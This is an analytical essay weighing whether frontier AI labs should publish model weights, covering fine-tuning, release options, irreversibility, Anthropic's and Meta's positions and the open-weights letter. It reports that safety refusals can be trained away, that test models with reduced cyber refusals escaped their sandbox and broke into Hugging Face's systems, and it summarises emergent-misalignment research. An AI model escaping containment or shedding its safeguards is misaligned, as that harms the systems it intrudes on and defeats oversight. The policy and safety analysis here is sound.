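# Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should publish the weights of their frontier AI models

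## What it means to publish weights and what the labs publish now

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. The weights and the architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, are enough to run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google (maker of Gemini) sell access to their frontier models and do not publish the weights. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, which are a few months behind the frontier.

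People disagree about whether the three American companies should publish the weights of their most capable models too. Published weights give researchers, businesses and governments a model that no supplier can withdraw or reprice, but they also give that model to criminals and hostile states. OpenAI and Google currently publish the weights of weaker models but not those of their strongest.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and training code. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with cloud companies that host the model under contract. Businesses mostly use closed models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. API customers need an account, pay for access and must follow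 usage rules.

### What a holder of the weights can do

Running a language model is arithmetic. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into lists of numbers, multiplies these by the weights in many successive layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The software can do all of this without contacting the company that trained the model.

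Running a published model requires enough memory to hold its parameters (its learned numbers, nearly all of them weights). Muse Spark Open, which Facebook's owner Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 816 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token, so the computers read a small part of the file at each step and can run it at a usable speed. Meta ran the model on such a pair and had it fix bugs and add features in an open-source iPhone app.

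People who run the model on their own machines keep their prompts and answers there. That privacy matters to a hospital or a defence ministry, but it also means the developer has no logs to search for signs of misuse.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. A law firm might train it on a few thousand of the firm's contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the original training, and the tools are standard. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for training Meta's model both on example answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, but the developer can then inspect the training data and refuse the job.

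Fine-tuning is also the usual way to remove safeguards. Input and output filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. Trained refusals, such as declining to help with a nerve agent, are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away with examples in which the model complies. Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, OpenAI did this itself to make "non-refusing" versions for biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reports strong results. The extra training probably stops casual users, but it is weaker protection against someone willing to retrain the model, because that person can change the weights that store it.

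Finally, a holder can serve the model to others. Seven companies, including Groq and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open through their own APIs on the day Meta released it. Many people therefore use open-weight models through an API, as they do closed models, but the host sets the rules instead of the developer. A customer who dislikes those rules can use the same model through another host or run it themselves.

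After publishing the weights, the developer can still set terms of use through a licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, while Meta wrote its own licence, which has commercial limits but still lets many developers use the model for free. A licence restrains companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does little to stop an anonymous user who already intends to break the law.

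### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", which is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. It must also supply what people need in order to do those things:

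- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information describes the training data but need not include all of it. A developer that trained on patient records cannot lawfully share them, so it must describe where they came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list where to get any data that is public or on sale. Some critics want developers to release all the training data, arguing that without it nobody can fully reproduce a model or check its security. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* responds that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models that can be trained on open data alone.

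Volunteers who tested the definition found that several models met it, including Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and T5 (an older Google model). They found that Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did not meet it because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases since then, and none supplies the data recipe that the definition requires. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Initiative has approved, but an approved licence alone does not make a model open source AI.

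For frontier models, an open-weight release therefore carries most of the danger of full openness but only part of the benefit. An attacker needs the weights and has little use for the training recipe, but a researcher who wants to know what went into a model, or to rebuild it without some of the data, needs the recipe, which the release leaves out. Open-source systems must also be free to use "for any purpose", so a developer that wants its licence to forbid weapons work, for example, has to give up the open-source label.

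### The options between secrecy and publication

A developer has at least five options, not only publishing the weights or selling access. This table lists them by how much control the developer keeps, from most to least.

| Option | Monitoring | Account bans | Later fixes | Withdrawal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Complete | Staff access only | Immediate | Yes | No sales |
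| Selected customers | Close, customer by customer | Yes | Immediate | Yes | Developer negotiates it |
| General API | Mostly automated | Yes, but users can come back under new names | Immediate, for everyone | Yes | Developer sets it |
| Weights for vetted parties | Whatever the holder reports | None; the developer can end the contract | Holder must install them | By contract, if the holder complies | Licence fee |
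| Public weights | None | None | Optional for every holder | None | Licence terms at most; hosts set their own prices |

A developer that uses a model only internally keeps all the controls and gets nearly all the benefit. Its engineers can work with the model, but outside researchers cannot examine it and may not know it exists.

Access for selected customers suits a model whose abilities are both useful and dangerous. A lab whose model is good at finding software flaws could give access first to the firms that maintain browsers and operating systems, so that they can fix their products before anyone else can use the model. The lab knows who each customer is, and there are few enough of them for people to read the logs.

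A general API opens the model to almost anyone who can pay, so software has to do most of the monitoring. But when someone finds a way around the model's refusals, the developer can add a filter that afternoon, and it applies to every customer at once. The developer can also retire the model and set its price. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth of the standard token prices of Astra, its strongest model. Customers may see this control as dependence, because the model may change, cost more or disappear, and their data passes through someone else's servers.

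Customers who can use a model only through an API can still copy some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. They do this by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A customer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

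Giving weights to vetted parties, such as a university laboratory or a government agency, is a bigger step than any of these, because the lab hands over the file itself. The holder can technically do anything a member of the public could do with a download. Only a contract and the holder's own security limit what happens to the weights. Meta tried a version of this with its first Llama model in February 2023, approving researchers case by case, and within weeks someone posted the weights on a public forum. Cloud companies that host closed models are in a similar position, though they have far better security and a large business to lose.

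With public weights, the developer keeps its name on the model, whatever the licence is worth, and the ability to publish a successor.

### Why nobody can undo a public release

A developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot take back an open one after release. *OpenAI publishes new open models*, from heise online, gives this difference as the reason for higher safety requirements. Meta put Muse Spark Open on four download platforms. Even if all four deleted the file at Meta's request, the hosting companies and everyone else who had saved it would still have it. Each copy is as good as the original and works without an internet connection, and Meta has no list of who holds one. Meta could release a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the flaw could keep using the old file.

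A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Before publishing, it therefore has to judge what people will be able to do with the model using fine-tuning methods and tools that do not yet exist. While it waits, everyone who would have used the weights goes without them. It also keeps the choice only as long as nobody steals the weights.

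The harm from mistakenly publishing a model's weights depends partly on what people can already do with existing models and tools. The risk that a release adds to this is called its marginal risk. If a new open-weight model can write convincing phishing emails, the marginal risk from that ability is close to zero, because many downloadable models can do the same. The marginal risk is large if the model can break into well-defended networks and no other downloadable model can. It is large even if a closed model with the same skill is on sale, because the closed model's developer can monitor its users and cut them off.

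The result of this comparison depends on when it is made. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A developer will find more added risk if it compares its model only with those people can download today than if it also counts those its rivals are likely to publish by the spring. This method can also miss a large total increase in risk, because each release in a series may add only a little to the one before.

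A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's own policy requires stronger safeguards, regardless of what other models can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. If the stronger safeguards run on the developer's servers, they do not apply to downloaded copies, so a model over such a threshold becomes very hard to publish. Meta also has thresholds for release and reports that Muse Spark Open met them.

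### Who publishes what in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, August 2026). Anthropic has published no Claude weights, and its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are closed. OpenAI released its general-purpose open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They came close to o4-mini and o3-mini, two of its smaller closed models of that year, but its best closed model is now Astra, from the GPT-6 generation. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and built it from the same research as Gemini 3 (Seroter, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, 2026). Its biology model CellGemma, released in December 2026, still builds on Gemma 4 (Razzaq, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, 2026). By then, Google's best closed models were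 Gemini 4 Argon and the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, both from October 2026 (石井, *2026年10月版「Google AI Updates」最新AIニュース*, 2026). Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August 2026 (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, which was the newest Muse Spark model that Meta listed at the time.

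## Anthropic's case for keeping the most capable weights closed

On 27 July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement about open-weight models on the company's website. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic had declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights. Critics accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

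Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The statement is mainly about what governments should do, but it also contains most of the reasons a company might give for not publishing the weights of its best model.

### Two dangers that a ban would not address

Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That government could use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply than it can now. This danger doesn't depend on whether the model's weights are published. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. No American business would download that model, so a ban on downloads would not affect it.

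Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks both risks may well be greater with open weights, because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But the proposed ban would bind legitimate US businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers, while a ransomware gang could ignore it and download Kimi K3. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield US AI companies from competition and says this has never been his goal.

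This is a good argument against a ban on using Chinese models, but a much weaker one against a ban on publishing dangerous models. A rule that stopped an American developer from releasing frontier weights would reduce what criminals could download, at least until someone abroad released an equally good model. Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category, but the testing rule he proposes could stop individual releases.

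Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. Economists use the term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. Published weights fit that definition well. The difficulty of excluding anyone also explains why he restricts the phrase to models without dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a developer that has published its weights cannot keep them from people who want to make one.

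### Chips, distillation and testing

Amodei proposes three measures in place of a ban. He says the United States should refuse to sell powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more computing power. China makes few advanced chips, so Amodei concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the US without American chips.

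The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), agrees that computing power is the only thing governments can realistically control, since chips are scarce and traceable while anyone can copy software at almost no cost. But it points out that Anthropic sells to US government and defence customers. Amodei is therefore objecting to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands. The firm thinks this objection may be correct as US policy but does not count it as a safety argument.

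The second measure Amodei wants is government action to deter industrial-scale distillation. Distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs do more with the chips they have. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the US frontier but not past it. Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with Claude, as TNW reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. This helps explain why, as Amodei says, companies can often identify these accounts only after a lot of distillation has taken place.

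Finally, Amodei says all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an attack would threaten China too.

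In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so his testing proposal was not a response to Kimi K3. In his July statement, he says he suspects that attackers would gain more than defenders from capable open models, especially in biology, but he wants to use tests to find out. He also mentions modular training as one method that might make open models safer.

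### The argument from irreversibility

The case for keeping frontier weights closed goes a step further than Amodei's statement, because it has to cover the period before good tests exist. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some frontier models could help people do severe harm if no safeguards were in place.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.
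3. Nobody can recall published weights.
4. Tests cannot yet show that a frontier model will stay harmless after other people have fine-tuned it and connected it to new tools.
5. Attackers cannot already download an equally dangerous model, and will not be able to for some time.
6. Selling access through an API gives users most of the benefit and lets the developer correct many of its mistakes.
7. If one option is irreversible and might cause severe harm, and another is reversible at an acceptable cost, a developer should choose the reversible one until it knows more.

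The conclusion is that a developer should keep its frontier weights closed for now. The last premise is a value judgement, while the other six are empirical claims for which the evidence varies a lot.

Published weights almost certainly cannot be recalled. It is also well established that safeguards can be removed from current models, as OpenAI's own non-refusing versions of gpt-oss show. Closed models, by contrast, can be withdrawn. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the White House flagged a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. No government could have taken Kimi K3 offline this way, because its weights are public. The episode also supports the case for open weights, since customers lost a product they depended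 on because of a dispute they had no part in.

Evidence that frontier models can do severe harm has grown in 2026. In a June essay, Amodei cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. In July, Mishcon de Reya still considered the public evidence incomplete, but thought the case for restricting weights would become much stronger once models consistently outperformed human experts at hacking. OpenAI gave Astra a "Critical" rating in September, which describes a level of capability close to that.

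The premise about what attackers can already download is the weakest, because it stops being true once open models catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 93 days on Raschka's measure. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January will be available for download around April. Keeping the weights closed would then prevent only the harm attackers would have done in those three months. That is enough time to patch many software flaws, but far too little to prepare for a new pathogen. Mishcon de Reya concludes that closed weights may gain time without materially changing the long-term outcome.

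Anthropic's complaint about distillation weakens its premise that API access is reversible. If a Chinese lab can train a model on Claude's answers and then publish that model's weights, some of Claude's abilities become public and nobody can recall them. Closed models can also cause damage directly. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced cyber refusals had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya. API access is still much easier to correct than a public release, but withdrawing it doesn't undo harm that people or models have already done.

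The value judgement resembles what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose, for illustration, that a release has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If a few months of further testing would reveal the danger, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs would-be users less than $1 billion. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, most of the risk remains whatever the developer does, and waiting is worth far less. Waiting is worth nothing if no test result could change the developer's mind, so a company that relies on this argument should be able to say what result would lead it to publish.

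### How Anthropic treats its own weights

*不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary, accuses Amodei of suppressing the open-source ecosystem, partly because Anthropic has never open-sourced a frontier model. Anthropic also withholds its old models, but the argument from irreversibility gives no reason to withhold a Claude model from several years ago that is weaker than what anyone can now download.

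Closed weights must also be protected from theft, since a stolen copy is as useful to an attacker as a downloaded one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger protection for the weights of models that could do more harm. In May 2025 the company applied the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The standard required strong protection against weight theft by criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and most employees.

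Anthropic's measures included requiring a second person to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Ordinary answers to customers are tiny compared with the weights, so a limit that lets those answers through would still make copying hundreds of gigabytes slow, giving security staff a good chance of noticing a theft.

ASL-3 did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or state-backed hackers who target Anthropic specifically, though Anthropic has since revised the policy. That exclusion is a problem for Amodei's argument because he worries mainly about authoritarian states, and a standard designed mostly to stop criminals may not stop those states from stealing the weights.

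Anthropic is evidently not satisfied with its weight security. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights", as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

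Amodei disclosed in the same essay that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. It kept selling its existing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on 9 November.

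The release pause shows that Anthropic is far from publishing frontier weights. It is withholding models even from customers whose accounts it can monitor and close, because it considers one layer of protection too weak. Downloaded weights would have none of these protections.

### Open weights in the November 2026 legislative plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, also outlines possible legislation for frontier AI with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. None of the five is specific to open weights.

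They would still affect any developer subject to the law that wanted to publish a frontier model. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a release or even a training run. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the combination as close to a licence to train. Labs would also have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, partly because someone could steal it before release.

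Regulators could not reverse a mistaken approval of open weights, so a cautious regulator would set a higher bar for open models even if the law did not mention them.

Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, under which AI companies are responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). How this would apply to open weights is unclear. The law firm Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent on whether publishing a frontier model that later enables a large attack would count as negligence.

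A US law would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba when they publish weights in China. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) criticises the plan for relying too little on international coordination. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. This criticism is especially strong for open weights, because one uncooperative publisher can supply everyone. Amodei's July statement addresses the problem more directly by calling for global testing.

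After Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, the engineer Jake Gold made a very different proposal. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on launch day, while internal models would be exempt. Gold believes this would slow AI development, presumably because rivals could sell the same model and leave its developer with less money for the next one. If the irreversibility argument is right, though, the law would make every product launch a risk that can't be undone. It would also encourage labs to keep their best models to themselves.

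### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Suppose an open model and a closed model are equally good at writing attack software. The closed one may pass testing because its developer can show the testers its filters, account checks and monitoring, but the testers have to assume that someone will strip out any safeguards on the open one. Above a certain level of ability, every open model therefore fails, while a well-guarded closed model passes. Nobody would be able to publish a frontier open-weight model, even though Amodei could truthfully say that he had never advocated a ban on them. Forkast makes the related complaint that Amodei's three measures add up to a compliance regime that favours established companies.

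Amodei replies that the strict tests would apply only near the frontier. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. His example was SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million cutoff. He also supported testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. Mishcon de Reya considers a capability threshold the right structure but does not think AI labs should set it alone.

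This reply works for startups and universities, but not for Meta or anyone else who wants to publish a model near the frontier. For them, the test would in effect ban the release of any model whose dangerous abilities remained after someone removed its safeguards. I think Amodei has to accept this, but he can reasonably argue that the rule would block the release because the model is dangerous, and that an open model without those abilities would pass.

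The position of the threshold is harder to defend. In July Amodei wanted tests for "sufficiently capable" models, which suggests a fixed level of ability. On X he described a moving level, with tests that get stricter as a model approaches the frontier. If the level is fixed, open models that trail closed ones by three months reach it three months later and lose their exemption. If it moves, they stay exempt, but their developers can then publish models with the same abilities that justified strict tests a few months earlier. A fixed level fits Amodei's worry about misuse better, and it would also stop more open releases.

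The US government was not planning either version in August 2026. On 4 August the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

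## The case for publishing frontier weights

Eleven days before the Trump administration told AI companies this, 25 companies and organisations had published an open letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. The letter has become the best-known statement in favour of open weights.

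Most of the letter defends the existence of open-weight models, and fewer of its arguments address whether a company should publish its *strongest* model. In an essay the following month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to arguing that companies should do so.

### The July 2026 letter

Nvidia's original version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is dated 24 July. The signatories start from the example of open-source software, which programmers began giving away in the 1980s and which now supports most of the internet. They want the United States to judge its lead in AI by how widely the technology spreads through the economy rather than by a single frontier model.

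Their economic argument is that published weights lower costs and make customers less dependent on developers. A university or a small company can build on a published model without paying to train one, and can choose a model that suits the job. When many companies can host or adapt the same model, they compete on price. A customer that holds the weights also keeps its data and its fine-tuned model in-house. Customers without the weights rely on the developer for access, which Anthropic's customers lost when Fable and Mythos went offline that summer.

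The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer, because closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If much of the economy runs on three or four closed models, one failure affects many users at once. Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. People defending computer networks also need models as good as those the attackers have.

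The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks": the developer loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories' answer is that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
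- treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but it fits published weights badly because the model will be on thousands of hard drives by the time someone demonstrates a serious harm. A regulator could still use the evidence to stop the next release.

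Comparing open weights to open-source software also overstates how easily outsiders could fix flaws. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can read the faulty lines, rewrite them and send the fix to everyone. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, and fixing a flaw usually takes more training, which may cause new problems. Without the training data and code, outsiders often cannot tell where a flaw came from. They can still find flaws by testing, and may well find some that the developer missed.

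### Who signed, and what signing commits them to

The first signatories of the open letter supporting open-weight models did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Constantin (2026) reported that afternoon in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI joined almost immediately, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same day, lists it among 32 signatories. By 26 July, Google had also signed and the total had reached 50, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Willison put the number at 235 on 2 August. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

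Anthropic is not on the list. Amodei's statement of 27 July was in effect its reply.

OpenAI could sign the letter without contradicting its warnings about open weights, because the letter contains no promise to publish anything. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies, two days before the letter came out, as warning Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models. A company can sign the letter, keep every frontier model closed, and still support restrictions that it doesn't consider premature. The passage on distillation also leaves signatories free to seek government action. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica notes, and a signatory can keep doing so by calling the practice unlawful extraction.

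Signing probably makes it awkward for OpenAI or Google to call for a general ban later, but it has very little bearing on what either should do with its own best model. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind, and many of the other signatories would also gain from open models.

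### Open models and open frontier models

Someone could accept everything in the letter and still think OpenAI should keep Astra closed, because existing open-weight models already provide many of the benefits the signatories describe. The table separates these from the benefits that would require the weights of the strongest models.

| Argument | What open models behind the frontier already provide | What frontier weights would add |
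|---|---|---|
| Access | Cheap, adaptable models for most everyday work | The same for the hardest tasks |
| Competition | Many hosts competing on price, and pressure on closed labs | Competition to host the best model |
| Customer control | A fallback that no supplier can withdraw | A fallback as good as the closed product |
| Outside research | Experiments on a model's internal workings | Experiments on behaviour found only in the strongest models |
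| Balance of power | Some independence from the leading labs | Equal models, for those with enough computing power |

The signatories nearly concede that few users need access to frontier weights, since they recommend small, specialised models for most work and "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". A company that sorts invoices would gain little from Fable's weights. A drug company working on a very hard problem might gain a lot, but it can usually buy access through an API unless its data is too sensitive to send out.

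The benefits of release, like those of restraint, are temporary. If other developers keep publishing and open models stay about three months behind, publishing a frontier model only gives users open weights of that quality about three months earlier, which weakens the case for taking the risk.

Customer control is a better argument for publishing frontier weights than access. If a bank has built its fraud checks around the best closed model, a three-month-old open model may be a weaker fallback than it seems, because it may fail on the difficult cases. The bank could manage much of the risk of losing its model by contracting with two closed suppliers, but that would not help if a government took both offline or the bank's regulator required the model to run on the bank's own machines.

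### What researchers can do with the weights

An API gives a researcher the model's answers and sometimes a few probabilities. With the weights, the researcher can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change them partway through to see how the answer changes. They can train the model on anything, including material the developer would refuse. They can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, when the developer of a closed model may have retired it.

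In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model sometimes behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Access to OpenAI's fine-tuning API was enough to discover the problem, which the researchers also saw in open-weight models.

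In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on bad medical advice until it misbehaved more generally. They then compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally, when it gave harmful answers with those when it gave acceptable ones. The average difference gave them a "direction", a pattern in those numbers. When they removed this pattern from the activations of other versions of the model, which they had trained on different data, most of the bad behaviour disappeared. This method requires reading and editing the model's internal state, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

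This is good evidence that science benefits from open-weight models. But the model had only 14 billion parameters and was far from the frontier even in 2025. Researchers can do a lot of this work on small models, which are also much cheaper to run.

The argument for publishing frontier weights depends on the limits of what researchers can learn from smaller models. A method that removes bad behaviour from a small model might fail on a much larger one, and some worrying abilities, such as recognising when a test is under way, may become strong only in the best models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can study these things in their own models, but without the weights, outsiders have to trust the companies' accounts.

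Independent research on frontier models may be possible without public release, though. A lab could give selected research groups the weights under contract, or build a service that lets them read and edit activations on the lab's own servers. Either would allow experiments like Soligo's without giving the model to criminals. The main objection is that the lab would choose the researchers and might prefer friendly ones, but an outside body could choose them instead. Only public weights would remove the need for permission entirely, which matters most to students, researchers in poor countries and the lab's critics.

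### Meta's policy from Llama to Muse

Meta is the obvious test of whether a large American company will publish its strongest models, because it has done so before. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg (2024) called Llama 3.1 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model". He argued that open source would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025).

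A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reports that Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities, as a reason to be careful about which models to publish. Meta then did not publish the weights of its next model family, Muse Spark.

Meta changed its policy again in August 2026. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, then promised five days later, on 10 August, to publish its weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay and Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use it commercially.

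On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, as it had promised. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) had reported that they would come "in coming weeks", and they took a little over nine weeks. Meta released the larger model under its own Muse Model License, which is more restrictive than Glimmer's license.

Meta therefore had Muse Spark 1.2 to itself for 71 days. In his essay, Zuckerberg writes that innovations in AI are copied within months, and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Whatever caused the delay, Meta kept roughly that advantage before giving the model away. Its record since August supports publishing strong models soon after launch, a more cautious policy than publishing the best model as soon as it is ready.

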